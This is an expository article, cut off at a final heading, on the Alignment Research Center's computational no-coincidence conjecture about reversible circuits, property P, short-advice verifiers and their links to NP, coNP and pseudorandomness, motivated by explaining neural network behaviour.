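# The computational no-coincidence conjecture: do surprising facts about circuits and neural networks always have short explanations?

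## Background: coincidences in mathematics, circuits and checkable certificates

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is a statement in theoretical computer science about facts that look too unlikely to be accidents. It is based on an informal idea that the mathematician Timothy Gowers called the no-coincidence principle. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) proposed that whenever an "apparently outrageous coincidence" turns up in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI safety, later applied the principle to logical circuits, where "outrageous" and "reason" can be defined more precisely.

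Gowers's leading example is the digits of π. A number is normal if every block of digits appears in it as often as it would in a random sequence, so each single digit appears 10% of the time, each pair 1% of the time, and so on. Mathematicians are close to certain that π is normal, but they have made almost no progress toward a proof. No one has even ruled out that every digit of π beyond some point is a 0 or a 1. Gowers defends the belief by arguing that a bias in π would need a reason, and that nearly all the reasons he can imagine would produce an effect visible within the first million digits. Computers have calculated trillions of digits, and nobody has found a pattern in them. So there is probably no argument that would explain a bias, and hence probably no bias.

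The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* considers the reverse case. Suppose that 3 made up 11% of the digits of π. The first million digits would then contain 110,000 threes instead of the expected 100,000, and chance alone would rarely shift the count by more than several hundred. Mathematicians would expect someone to eventually explain the excess, rather than put it down to luck. The explanation might fall well short of a proof, but a listener could reply "Oh, I get it now".

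Smaller surprises don't need an explanation. Gowers took five digits from the middle of 2^1200, added them to a million and got 1,006,441, which is prime. Only about 7% of numbers that size are prime, but events with a 7% chance happen often. He also limits the principle to "natural" statements, since anyone can construct an artificial formula with a strange property, and he spends much of the essay on what "natural" could mean.

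### Reasons, proofs and extrapolation

Some seemingly outrageous coincidences are real, and ARC gives Chebyshev's bias as an example. Every prime except 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and in the long run each class contains half of the primes. But in an 1853 letter, the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev remarked that the primes with remainder 3 seem to be more numerous. Among the primes up to x, those with remainder 1 never outnumber those with remainder 3 for any x below 26,861, a bound cited in *Chebyshev's bias and generalized Riemann hypothesis* (Alamadhi, Planat and Solé, 2011).

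John Littlewood proved in 1914 that the lead changes hands infinitely often, so "more numerous" needs a careful definition. The plain proportion of values of x at which the remainder-3 primes are ahead does not converge. In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak solved this by weighting each x by 1/x, a method that *Modeling Chebyshev's Bias in the Gaussian Primes as a Random Walk* (2016) explains in elementary terms. By this measure, the remainder-3 primes lead 99.59% of the time.

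The imbalance comes from the squares of primes. If each prime counts as 1 and each square of a prime as one half, the two classes have roughly equal totals, apart from some oscillation. The square of an odd prime always leaves a remainder of 1, so the remainder-1 class gets all the squares and has fewer primes, by about √x / ln x on average. The same happens with divisors other than 4. *Sums of two squares are strongly biased towards quadratic residues* (2021) summarises Rubinstein and Sarnak's finding that one class of primes tends to lead another exactly when perfect squares can fall into the second class and not into the first.

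That paragraph explains why the bias exists but does not prove it. Rubinstein and Sarnak's proof assumes the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which fixes where certain functions that govern the primes take the value zero, and linear independence, which rules out exact arithmetical relations among the heights of those zeros. Neither assumption had been proved when ARC published its post, but the first now has been. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, that covers the Riemann hypothesis and the generalized form needed here, as Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. It does not cover linear independence, so the 99.59% figure is still conditional. *Chebyshev's bias without linear independence* (2025) avoids that assumption, but only by counting the primes with weights.

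Alpöge's proof is also a good example of the opposite situation, in which a proof exists before people understand it. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Within a day, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library had certified it. They ended their statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), by looking forward to work that will explain the new ideas. Within five days of the announcement, a team including Anthropic staff had rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines. The 22 November draft of Rubinstein's guide for human readers was 265 pages long and still left thirteen intermediate claims unproved.

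The cognitive scientist Simon DeDeo gives an everyday example in *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024). A teacher cannot split a class of 83 students into equal groups because 83 is prime. Trying every group size and listing the failures is also a valid proof, and for 83 the list is short. DeDeo then supposes that Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, fails for some number a thousand digits long. In principle, someone could prove the failure by subtracting each smaller prime from that number and showing that the result is never prime. That proof would have more than 10^990 steps, and DeDeo doubts that anything so long should count as a good reason.

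The no-coincidence principle is different from ordinary induction, the expectation that an observed pattern will continue. If 11% of the first million digits of π were threes, induction would lead us to expect about 11% in the next million. The no-coincidence principle implies only that there is a reason for the excess, and that reason might imply that the excess persists or that it soon disappears. If the threes continued at 11% forever for no reason, induction would have succeeded and the no-coincidence principle would be false.

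One of Gowers's examples is the number e^(π√163), which is 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, with twelve nines right after the decimal point. Anyone who had calculated only that far would guess that it was a whole number. The number equals a series that begins 640320³ + 744 and continues with tiny terms, which explains both why the nines appear and why they stop. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, an earlier ARC paper, similarly distinguish accumulating observations from having what they call a heuristic argument, a reason to accept an estimate until someone notices structure that changes it.

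### Circuits and certificates

ARC chose to study circuits because it needed a setting where coincidences are plentiful and easy to define. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates that turns one string of bits (0s and 1s) into another. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. A NOT gate swaps 0 and 1. With enough gates, a circuit can add, multiply or do anything else a computer can do to inputs of a fixed length.

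Many mathematical claims translate into claims about circuits. For Goldbach's conjecture, ARC describes a circuit that receives five numbers k, p, q, a and b, and outputs 1 when p + q = 2k and the product ab equals neither p nor q. The conjecture then amounts to this: for every k above 1 there are p and q above 1 such that the circuit outputs 1 whatever a and b one feeds in, so long as both are above 1. (Strictly, one needs a separate circuit for each size of number.)

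A gate is reversible if its output determines its input. NOT is reversible, but AND is not, because an output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10. The standard reversible substitute for AND is the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first two bits through unchanged and flips the third when the first two are both 1, so it swaps 110 and 111 and leaves the other six strings unchanged. Applying it twice restores the original input, so it is reversible. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two.

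A reversible circuit contains only invertible gates, so it permutes the strings of a given length, and every string is the output of exactly one input. Running the inverse of each gate in the opposite order recovers the input from the output.

ARC uses ideas from complexity theory, the study of how much work a computation takes, to define what counts as a short reason for a circuit's behaviour. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Long multiplication runs in polynomial time because multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. Trying every input of a circuit does not run in polynomial time, because each extra input bit doubles the work. A circuit with 100 input bits has 2^100 inputs, which would take about 40 trillion years to try at a billion per second.

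An answer that is hard to find is often easy to check. Gowers challenges his readers to find the two prime factors of 35,873,023. Finding them by hand takes a long time, but a reader who is told that they are 5,347 and 6,709 can confirm it with one multiplication. The pair of factors is a certificate, a short piece of information that lets a fast algorithm confirm an answer.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have certificates of this kind. For example, 5,347 certifies the answer "yes" to "Does 35,873,023 have a factor between 1 and 6,000?" The class coNP contains the questions whose "no" answers have certificates. "Does 35,873,023 have a factor between 1 and 5,000?" has the answer "no", and the complete factorization certifies it because both factors exceed 5,000 and fast algorithms can confirm that they are prime. Questions about factors belong to both NP and coNP,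 which Gowers points out is rare among the natural problems in NP.

Deciding whether a circuit outputs 1 on some input is a problem in NP, because such an input certifies a "yes" answer. Deciding whether a circuit outputs 0 on every input is in coNP, because a single input that yields 1 certifies a "no" answer. A table of the circuit's outputs on all inputs would certify a "yes" answer to the second problem, but it would be exponentially long. Nobody knows a kind of short certificate that works for every circuit, and most complexity theorists believe that none exists, which is to say that NP ≠ coNP.

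This belief raises a problem for a simple reading of Gowers, in which a "reason" is a short proof. If NP ≠ coNP, then any fixed proof system leaves some true statements without short proofs, and DeDeo stresses that there would be a great many of them. Anyone who accepts the simple reading has to explain why mathematicians seem to encounter such statements so seldom. DeDeo considers whether mathematicians steer towards provable statements without noticing, and whether a statement can have a good reason to be true but no efficient proof, as Chebyshev's bias might suggest. ARC's conjecture depends on something like the second possibility, namely evidence that is short and quick to check but weaker than proof.

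### The conjecture and its origin

Researchers at ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and published it in February 2025. It concerns a property of reversible circuits, defined by the absence of a particular kind of input, that is so improbable that chance should essentially never produce it. Some circuits have the property anyway. According to the conjecture, there is a single fast algorithm, the verifier, that accepts all of these circuits when given a suitable short string of advice for each one, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever advice it is given. ARC hopes the advice would identify the structure in the circuit responsible for the property, and so serve as Gowers's "reason".

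ARC posed the problem for its relevance to neural networks as well as its mathematical interest. Its researchers want to use a trained network's internal structure to explain why it does so much better at its task than a random network would. They believe such explanations exist because, like Gowers, they believe surprising mathematical structure always has an explanation. They found other researchers divided over this, and a precise conjecture gave both sides something definite to argue about. ARC has said that its confidence in its wider research agenda rests at least partly on the conjecture, although by the time of publication its staff had not worked on it directly for a while.

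## The property, and why chance cannot account for it

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits with 3n wires, where n is any whole number. A circuit has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

When n = 1, there are three wires and eight possible strings, and P is not very surprising. Four of the strings end in 0 (000, 010, 100 and 110), and to satisfy P the circuit must send these to the four strings that end in 1. Of the 40,320 ways to permute eight strings, 576 do so, or one in 70. This fraction shrinks very quickly as n grows.

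### The chance estimate

To estimate the odds, the Alignment Research Center treats the circuit as if someone had drawn its permutation uniformly at random from all permutations of the 3n-bit strings. An input that ends in n zeros has 2n other bits that can vary, so there are 2^(2n) such inputs. A random output ends in n zeros with probability 2^(−n). Multiplying the two gives an average of 2^n zero pairs. For P to hold, all 2^(2n) inputs must miss, and if they were independent the probability of that would be

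(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

The approximation works because (1 − 1/N)^N is close to 1/e when N is large. Here N is 2^n and the exponent is N², so the result is roughly (1/e)^N.

The inputs are not quite independent, because no two can share an output. Counting permutations exactly gives about e^(−2^n − 1) instead. This is smaller by a factor of 2.7, which is negligible at this scale.

When n = 10, the circuit has 30 wires, and 1,048,576 inputs end in ten zeros. A random permutation gives each of these inputs a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so it has 1,024 zero pairs on average. The standard deviation is about 32, so even a permutation with only 900 zero pairs would be rare. The chance of having no zero pairs is about e^(−1024), or 1 in 10^445, and each increase of n by 1 squares that probability.

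P is so improbable because of the third group of n wires. With only 2n wires, 2^n inputs would end in n zeros, each with a 2^(−n) chance of forming a zero pair. A random permutation would then have one zero pair on average, and about 37% of random permutations would have none.

### Random circuits

The conjecture is about random circuits rather than random permutations, so stating it also requires a method for drawing a random circuit. ARC suggests circuits with n² layers of n gates each, where every gate has three inputs and three outputs. In each layer, the 3n wires are randomly assigned to the gates, three to each, and each gate is chosen uniformly at random from the 40,320 permutations of the three-bit strings. A circuit with n = 10 has 100 layers and 1,000 gates. ARC doubts that the exact method matters much, so long as the circuits are deep enough to mix their inputs well.

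The gates need three wires because reversible gates on two wires can generate only affine permutations, as Gay, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits*, which ARC cites on the subject. In an affine permutation, each output bit is the XOR of some of the input bits (1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise), possibly negated. Finding a zero pair would then mean solving n linear equations in 2n unknowns, which a computer can do quickly, so whenever P held, it would be easy to explain.

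Some sets of three-bit gates also fail. The Toffoli gate alone is an obvious example, because it never changes 000. A circuit made only of Toffoli gates therefore sends the all-zero string to itself, which is a zero pair, so no such circuit has P. If the conjecture were restricted to these circuits, with its random circuits also built only from Toffoli gates, it would be trivially true, since a verifier could reject everything.

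ARC's recipe avoids the problem because seven in eight of its possible gates change 000. Gay and colleagues use a smaller set of gates, each of which flips one bit whenever some function of two other bits equals 1. The function can be any of the sixteen on two bits, including the one that always equals 1, which makes the gate a plain NOT. Half of these functions equal 1 when both bits are 0, so half of the gates also change the all-zero string.

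### Counting the circuits

An event with probability e^(−2^n) can still happen if it has enough opportunities. Each circuit is another opportunity for P to hold, so the probability of P is informative only when compared with the number of circuits.

One can count the circuits in ARC's distribution from the number of bits needed to describe one. For each layer, the description lists the order in which the 3n wires enter the gates, which takes log₂((3n)!) bits, and the permutation at each gate, which takes about 15.3 bits per gate. The "naive" column below gives the total for n² layers. This total is too high because it counts circuits as different even if they differ only in the order of the gates within a layer or of the wires within a gate. The next column removes that duplication. The last column gives the improbability of P in bits, which is about 1.44 × 2^n.

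| n | Gates | Bits to describe the circuit (naive) | Bits without duplicates | Improbability of P in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 26,070 | 21,306 | 1,477 |
| 16 | 4,096 | 114,621 | 92,705 | 94,548 |
| 17 | 4,913 | 138,710 | 112,041 | 189,097 |
| 20 | 8,000 | 231,247 | 186,136 | 1,512,775 |

At n = 10, chance alone could produce circuits with P. If 2^26,070 circuits each had an independent 2^(−1,477) chance of having P, about 2^24,593 of them would have it. By the naive count, which includes duplicate circuits, chance is still enough at n = 16, but at n = 17 the expected number of circuits with P falls to about 2^(−50,000). If duplicates are excluded, chance is no longer enough at n = 16. The gap then widens fast, because the length of a circuit's description grows only a little faster than n³, while the exponent in the improbability doubles each time n increases by 1.

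ARC's researchers state the general rule in terms of selection. Suppose statements of some kind take 10 bits to specify and should be true 1% of the time. There are about a thousand such statements, so around ten should be true by luck, with no further reason needed. In the same way, b bits of selection can account for a coincidence whose probability is around 2^(−b), but not for a much less likely one. Searching through every circuit in the distribution at n = 17 would use at most 138,710 bits of selection, which is too few to account for a coincidence of 189,097 bits.

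Bigger circuits take more bits to describe, so a big enough circuit could have P by chance, but it would need close to 2^n gates. Such circuits don't contradict the conjecture, because the verifier's time limit grows with the size of the circuit. When a circuit has nearly 2^n gates, the verifier can run it on all 2^(2n) relevant inputs in time polynomial in the circuit's size.

### Circuits that have the property anyway

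Circuits with P are nevertheless easy to build. ARC's example uses 3n NOT gates to negate every bit, so an input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n ones. A single NOT gate on the last wire would also work.

These circuits exist at every n, including the sizes at which, by the counting argument, no circuit should have P. That argument is based on the assumption that each circuit computes a permutation chosen independently at random, which is plainly wrong for some circuits.

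The size of the error can be calculated. In ARC's distribution, exactly one gate in each layer touches the last wire. Of the 40,320 possible gates, 576 leave that wire's bit unchanged whatever the other two bits are, and another 576 always flip it, which together make up one gate in 35. If the gate on the last wire is one of these in all n² layers, and the number of flips is odd, then the last bit is negated and P holds. This happens with probability ½ × 35^(−n²).

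For n = 17 that probability is about 2^(−1,483). Nobody will ever draw such a circuit by accident, but the probability is still far higher than the 2^(−189,097) that the random-permutation model gives for P as a whole. From n = 8 on, the probability of this mechanism alone exceeds the model's probability for P. The mechanism is also easy to verify, because a checker only needs to be told which wire to follow and can then check the n² gates on it. ARC conjectures that every circuit with P has some structure, however intricate, that a short piece of advice can expose in a comparable way.

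### What mathematicians have proved about random circuits

The chance estimate assumes that a typical random circuit behaves like a random permutation. Gowers was the first to study whether this is true, in 1996. He was interested in circuits as a model for block ciphers, the scrambling procedures used in much practical encryption.

The usual measure of how closely random circuits resemble random permutations is k-wise independence. The circuits are approximately k-wise independent, with error ε, if for any k different inputs fixed in advance, the probability of any event involving the k outputs together differs by at most ε from its probability under a truly random permutation. When ε is small, an observer who sees only those k input-output pairs can do little better than guess whether they came from a random circuit or a truly random permutation, even with unlimited computing power.

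The proofs follow the k strings through the circuit. Each random gate changes them a little, so they take a random walk through the possible sets of k strings. The spectral gap of the walk measures how quickly its distribution stops depending on the starting point. With m wires (3n in ARC's notation), about (mk + log(1/ε))/gap gates are enough, so a larger gap allows shorter circuits.

Gowers proved that the gap is at least one over some polynomial in m and k. Hoory, Magen, Myers and Rackoff improved the bound to roughly 1/(m²k²), and Brodsky and Hoory improved it to 1/(m²k). *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits* (He and O'Donnell, 2024), which traces these improvements, brought it to about 1/(mk), ignoring a logarithmic factor.

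Chen, Haah and colleagues (2024) then removed the dependence on k in *Incompressibility and spectral gaps of random circuits*. They proved that the gap is at least of order 1/m³ for every k, and at least 1/m, up to logarithmic factors, for k up to about 2^(m/6). About m²k gates are enough for k-wise independence, again up to logarithmic factors. Their circuits are close to ARC's, since each gate is a random choice among all 40,320 permutations and acts on three random wires. The main difference is that they apply gates one at a time instead of in layers.

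*More Efficient k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* (Gretta, He and Pelecanos, 2024) shows that about mk × log(1/ε) gates are enough, which is an improvement when the error ε does not have to be extremely small. Gay and colleagues replaced random wiring with a fixed pattern. They arranged the wires in a row, let each gate act on three neighbours, and obtained k-wise independence at a depth of about m × k². On a two-dimensional grid, a depth of about √m × k³ is enough. A row needs a depth of roughly m, because in a much shallower circuit the first wire could not influence the last.

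These theorems limit how often random circuits have P. If the circuits are pairwise independent (k = 2) with a small enough error, the number of zero pairs has nearly the same mean and variance as under a random permutation, and both are about 2^n. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a circuit has no zero pairs is then at most the variance divided by the square of the mean, or about 2^(−n). Circuits with n³ gates are long enough to be this close to pairwise independent once n is large. So in the model that Chen and colleagues studied, at most an exponentially small fraction of random circuits have P. ARC's researchers had said that they would have to abandon the conjecture if P turned out to be common among random circuits.

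The bound is much weaker than e^(−2^n), and pairwise independence alone cannot improve it by much. A random affine permutation is exactly three-wise independent, and therefore pairwise independent, yet it has P with probability close to 2^(−n−1). k-wise independence with larger k gives a stronger bound, of order 2^(−nk/2) for fixed even k. But Gay and colleagues note that circuits of polynomial size cannot be k-wise independent once k exceeds every polynomial. For ARC's circuits, the single mechanism on the last wire already rules out a bound close to e^(−2^n).

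Chen and colleagues also proved that random circuits are incompressible. A random circuit with L gates almost never has an equivalent with fewer than L/p(m) gates, where p is a fixed polynomial. This holds until L is exponentially large. The result fits ARC's picture of most random circuits as having no special structure, but it does not exclude subtler structure that leaves the number of gates almost unchanged.

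### What remains a conjecture

None of these theorems covers an observer who can examine any polynomial number of outputs and run any polynomial-time test on them. Circuits are pseudorandom if no such observer can distinguish them from random permutations. Gowers conjectured that sufficiently deep random reversible circuits are pseudorandom. To justify its chance estimate, ARC appeals to a sharper form of the conjecture, in which a depth of roughly n is enough.

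William He and Ryan O'Donnell explain where a depth of about n could come from. In 2004, Hoory, Magen, Myers and Rackoff proposed that a permutation composed of simple local steps is pseudorandom if it is four-wise independent. Three-wise independence is not enough. Affine permutations have it, but they are easy to recognise because the XOR of the outputs for any three inputs is the output for the XOR of those inputs. Nobody knew of an efficient attack on four-wise independent compositions. If the proposal were right, the theorems on k-wise independence would immediately imply that random circuits of depth about n are pseudorandom.

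The proposal is false. *When Simple Permutations Mix Poorly* (Dujmovic, Pelecanos and Tessaro, 2025) constructs a random local step whose repeated composition is four-wise independent but not pseudorandom. The construction also works with any other constant in place of four. "Local" here means that each output bit depends on a bounded number of input bits, although one step may act on every wire at once. The counterexample is a purpose-built permutation rather than a circuit of independent random gates. It removes an argument that ARC's circuits are pseudorandom, but gives no reason to think that they aren't.

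In *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes*, Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba (2026) found a counterexample of the same kind among quantum circuits whose gates each act on at most two quantum bits. Nearly all the gates are Clifford gates, a restricted family that leaves a recognisable pattern in the output. Adding an occasional gate from outside the family makes the circuits imitate randomness to any fixed order but does not erase the pattern. Dujmovic et al. describe Gowers's conjecture as still wide open for ordinary reversible circuits. A proof would establish that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert), and hence that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, not property P.

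Reversible circuits can be pseudorandom if one-way functions exist, and He and O'Donnell show how to build such circuits by adapting a standard construction from cryptography. It is an open question whether reversible circuits drawn at random are also pseudorandom.

Even a proof of that would not establish the figure of e^(−2^n). Zero pairs are so sparse that a polynomial-time test would almost never find one, so it could not detect their absence. A cryptographer could reroute the outputs of a pseudorandom permutation's few zero pairs, giving it property P while keeping it pseudorandom. Pseudorandomness would make it reasonable to treat a circuit as random until someone finds structure in it, but the estimate for P would remain heuristic. It would be open to revision if someone noticed, for example, that no gate mixes the last wire with the others.

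## The verifier, its advice and the 99% clause

A checker that follows the last wire can confirm that its bit always flips, but it is no help with a circuit that has P for some other reason. The conjecture is that a single algorithm can deal with every reason there is. As the Alignment Research Center formulates it, there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which takes a reversible circuit C on 3n bits and an advice string π, and meets two conditions:

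- Completeness: for every circuit C that has P, there is some advice π, of length polynomial in the size of C, with which V accepts C.
- Soundness: for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice exists.

The same V has to work for every circuit and every n, but the advice can differ from circuit to circuit. If V could differ too, the conjecture would be trivial, because for any circuit with P there is an algorithm that accepts that circuit and nothing else. The advice has to exist and V has to check it quickly, but there doesn't need to be a fast way to find it.

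The limit on the advice's length rules out a full table of outputs. At n = 20, even a table restricted to the inputs that end in 20 zeros would take about 66 trillion bits, compared with about 231,000 for the circuit. ARC suspects that the length of advice needed grows at most linearly with the circuit's size, apart from logarithmic factors.

Soundness covers every advice string, including misleading ones. V would fail if it accepted typical random circuits with even one advice string in a trillion. But V can accept some circuits that have a zero pair, as long as those it accepts make up a small enough share of random circuits, whereas a checker of ordinary proofs must never accept a false statement.

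### When a random circuit has the property

V has to accept any random circuit that happens to have P, and these circuits count toward the 1% of random circuits it may accept. At n = 1 they exceed that 1%, because a random circuit is then a single gate, and 1 in 70 of those (1.4%) have P. So the conjecture makes sense only for larger n, unless the 99% covers only random circuits for which P is false. Glauber De Bona states the conjecture that way in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, and ARC's Jacob Hilton has called the restriction "a bit more natural".

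Suppose a fraction α of random circuits have P. A verifier that meets the restricted condition accepts all of these and at most 1% of the rest, so it accepts at most 1% + 0.99α of all random circuits. The excess, 0.99α, shrinks to zero as n grows if α does. A verifier for the original version always meets the restricted condition too, because it accepts every circuit with P, and leaving those out can only lower the proportion it accepts. The theorems on pairwise independence bound α by about 2^(−n) in a model very close to ARC's, so the choice between the versions should hardly matter.

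ARC's remark that the exact distribution matters little applies only if P holds for well under 1% of random circuits, so that V has some room for error. A reader of ARC's post pointed out that some ways of drawing random circuits probably give P exactly 1% of the time. V could then make no mistakes, which would be as demanding as requiring NP = coNP. ARC's researchers replied that they mean natural distributions, under which they believe P is exceptionally rare, probably exponentially so.

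### The same claim about sets

Let S be the set of circuits that V accepts with at least one advice string. S is in NP, because the advice certifies that a circuit is in S. Conversely, every set in NP has such a verifier. So the conjecture is equivalent to the claim that some set in NP contains every circuit that has P, but at most 1% of random circuits.

The set of circuits with P is in coNP, because a zero pair certifies that a circuit lacks P. Most complexity theorists would expect this set to lie outside NP. The conjecture is that some larger set in NP contains every circuit with P but leaves out 99% of random circuits.

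The conjecture can also be stated in terms of the circuits outside S. These make up at least 99% of random circuits, and all of them have a zero pair because none has P. They form a coNP set, since an advice string that V accepts for a circuit certifies that the circuit is in S. The conjecture is thus equivalent to the claim that at least 99% of random circuits share some coNP property that guarantees a zero pair.

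This property can be thought of as the absence of structure. Anyone who finds structure in a circuit can point it out, but there may be no short way to show that a circuit has none. For circuits close to ARC's, all but a tiny fraction are already known to have zero pairs. The conjecture adds that a coNP condition can separate ordinary circuits from odd ones so that every ordinary circuit has a zero pair. The difficult question is whether any such condition can hold without exceptions.

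### Why the verifier has to make mistakes

ARC gives an example in which V almost certainly has to accept circuits that lack P. The example is a circuit that does nothing with its first n bits and has no discernible structure on the other 2n. The idle bits cannot affect whether an input and its output both end in n zeros, so P depends only on the smaller circuit acting on the other 2n bits. If that circuit behaves like a random permutation, it has no zero pairs with probability about 1/e, or 37%.

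About 37% of circuits of this type have P, and V must accept all of those. The only visible difference between them and the other 63% is that they have no zero pair among the 2^n inputs to a circuit that looks random, and no short certificate is known that would show this. The natural solution is for V to use the advice to find the n idle bits and accept every circuit that has them, even though most of these circuits lack P.

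These mistakes add almost nothing to V's error rate on random circuits, because idle bits are so rare in them. In ARC's distribution, a gate has a 1 in 1,680 chance of leaving a given wire unchanged and ignoring its value. At n = 10 the wire passes through 100 gates, so the chance that all of them do this is about 1 in 10^322, and the example needs ten such wires.

As the same example shows, acceptance is evidence that P is no longer an outrageous coincidence for this circuit, but it does not show that P is true. A circuit with n idle bits has about a 37% chance of satisfying P, compared with an estimated e^(−2^n) for an ordinary circuit. In ARC's terms, the idle bits are compelling evidence that P "may be true".

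### Why the property is hard to certify

V would not need to make errors if there were a short, reliable certificate for P. To show how much such a certificate would achieve, ARC translates circuit satisfiability into a question about P. A Boolean circuit A, with n input bits and one output bit, is satisfiable if it outputs 1 on at least one input, and the problem is to decide whether a given circuit is satisfiable.

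From A, one builds a reversible circuit C′ on 3n bits. Split its input into three blocks of n bits each, x, y and z. Then

- if A(x) = 1, C′ outputs (x, y, z), leaving everything unchanged;
- if A(x) = 0, C′ outputs (x, y, z̄), where z̄ is z with every bit negated.

C′ is reversible because it leaves x unchanged. Applying C′ a second time therefore gives the same value of A(x) and undoes the first application.

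An input to C′ ends in n zeros when z is all zeros. If A(x) = 1, the output also ends in n zeros, and C′ has a zero pair. If A(x) = 0, the output ends in n ones, so this input gives no zero pair. C′ therefore has a zero pair exactly when some x satisfies A, and it has P exactly when A is unsatisfiable. ARC's footnote giving this construction mistakenly ends with "satisfiable", which would make the construction an argument for NP-hardness rather than the coNP-hardness ARC needs.

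With n = 2, suppose A outputs 1 when both of its input bits are 1. C′ then sends 110100 to itself, which is a zero pair. If A instead requires its first bit to be both 1 and 0, it never outputs 1, so C′ always negates the last two bits. C′ then has P for the same reason as ARC's circuit of NOT gates. If A is large and tangled, this behaviour could be very hard to recognise, because seeing that C′ always negates z amounts to seeing that A is unsatisfiable.

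Unsatisfiability is coNP-complete, meaning it is in coNP and a polynomial-time algorithm can translate any other problem in coNP into it. Since ARC's construction translates unsatisfiability into P, P is coNP-hard. A general method for producing short, reliable certificates for P would therefore produce them for every problem in coNP.

The construction doesn't specify how to compute A(x) from small reversible gates. This normally requires spare wires that start at 0, but C′ has none, since y and z can hold anything. Jordan (2013), in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*, dealt with the same difficulty for the related problem of deciding whether two reversible circuits compute the same permutation of all their wires. He used David Barrington's theorem that a sequence of permutations of five objects, each determined by a single input bit, can evaluate any logical formula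 of small depth. Together, the permutations rotate the five objects in a fixed way if the formula is true and leave them in place if it is false.

In Jordan's circuit the five objects are wires, and their values don't matter. The circuit swaps two of them, applies the sequence, swaps the two again and applies the sequence in reverse. If the formula is false, the steps cancel, but if it is true, the swaps and the rotation don't commute and some wires end up in new places. A similar technique completes ARC's construction. There, flipping one wire of z would work as well as flipping all n, and formulas of small depth are already general enough for coNP-completeness.

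### From 99% to 100%

If the soundness condition covered 100% of the random circuits for which P is false, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. V would accept exactly the circuits with P, so P would be in NP. Because P is coNP-hard, all of coNP would then be in NP. The two classes would therefore be equal, as Jordan notes, since a problem in NP but outside coNP would have a complement in coNP but outside NP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, then P is in NP and has a verifier that never errs.

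ARC's researchers, like most complexity theorists, think that NP ≠ coNP. They are committed to the view that relaxing 100% to 99% turns a false statement into a true one. Hilton defends this by pointing out that 99% of random objects, but not 100%, look random. In a long random string of bits, the proportion of zeros is almost certainly between 49.9% and 50.1%, and there is almost certainly no long run of alternating zeros and ones. Every such regularity has exceptions, though, and a statement about all strings must also hold for those exceptions.

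In the same way, V can accept odd-looking circuits without working out whether they have P. Hilton suggests that it could start by counting the types of gate. At n = 20, a random circuit has 8,000 gates, of which about 7,000 change the string 000, with a standard deviation of about 30. V could accept every circuit in which this count is below 6,800 or above 7,200, since the count for a random circuit is almost never outside that range. V would then accept a circuit made entirely of Toffoli gates, which a perfect verifier would have to reject because no such circuit has P.

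This makes V's task easier, but it is hard to say by how much. Crude tests can detect obvious irregularities, but they don't help V recognize a circuit whose statistics are all normal and which has P because of some intricate arrangement of its gates. V still has to accept every such circuit.

### Proving or disproving the conjecture

If NP = coNP, property P would have a perfect verifier and the conjecture would be true (in the version restricted to circuits without P, or in the original version for large n). A disproof would therefore show that NP ≠ coNP. It would also show that NP differs from the class P of problems solvable in polynomial time, because an algorithm that answers a question also answers its negation, so NP would equal coNP if the two classes were equal. De Bona is inclined to think the conjecture is false, but concludes that disproving it should be rather hard.

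A disproof would also have to be indirect. One commenter on ARC's post argued that an explicit counterexample would be an infinite family of circuits, all with P, for which the necessary advice grows faster than any polynomial. Establishing it would require a proof that every circuit in the family has P. But that proof would have a fixed length, so a verifier that checks proofs could take it as advice, with a small addition to identify the circuit, and accept the whole family. Eric Neyman, who wrote ARC's post, agreed that this works against constructive disproofs, but said someone could still show that every V misses some circuit without exhibiting one.

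The conjecture may also be impossible to prove. ARC thinks that, if true, it is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms underlying nearly all of mathematics. This would mean that the axioms neither prove nor refute it. ARC expects this because nobody is likely to be able to rule out a circuit that has P by sheer luck. The expected number of such circuits is negligible once n reaches 17, but that does not prove there are none.

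If a verifier V with definite limits on its running time and advice fails, it fails at some n. An exhaustive calculation at that n would find either a circuit with P that V never accepts, or too many random circuits that it does accept. In principle, then, ZFC can prove that any such verifier that fails is faulty. So if the axioms cannot settle whether V works, then V works, although nobody could prove this from the axioms alone.

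ARC still thinks it is realistic to find a specific V that probably satisfies the conjecture, even if no one can ever prove it does. To distinguish being convincing from being provable, Hilton cites John Conway's paper *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems*, which calls a statement "probvious" if a convincing heuristic argument supports it. Some sympathetic readers are more pessimistic. In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, Dmitry Vaintrob, who spent about three months at ARC, expects any sufficiently ambitious version of the no-coincidence principle to be either false or unprovable.

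### How much the 99% could rise

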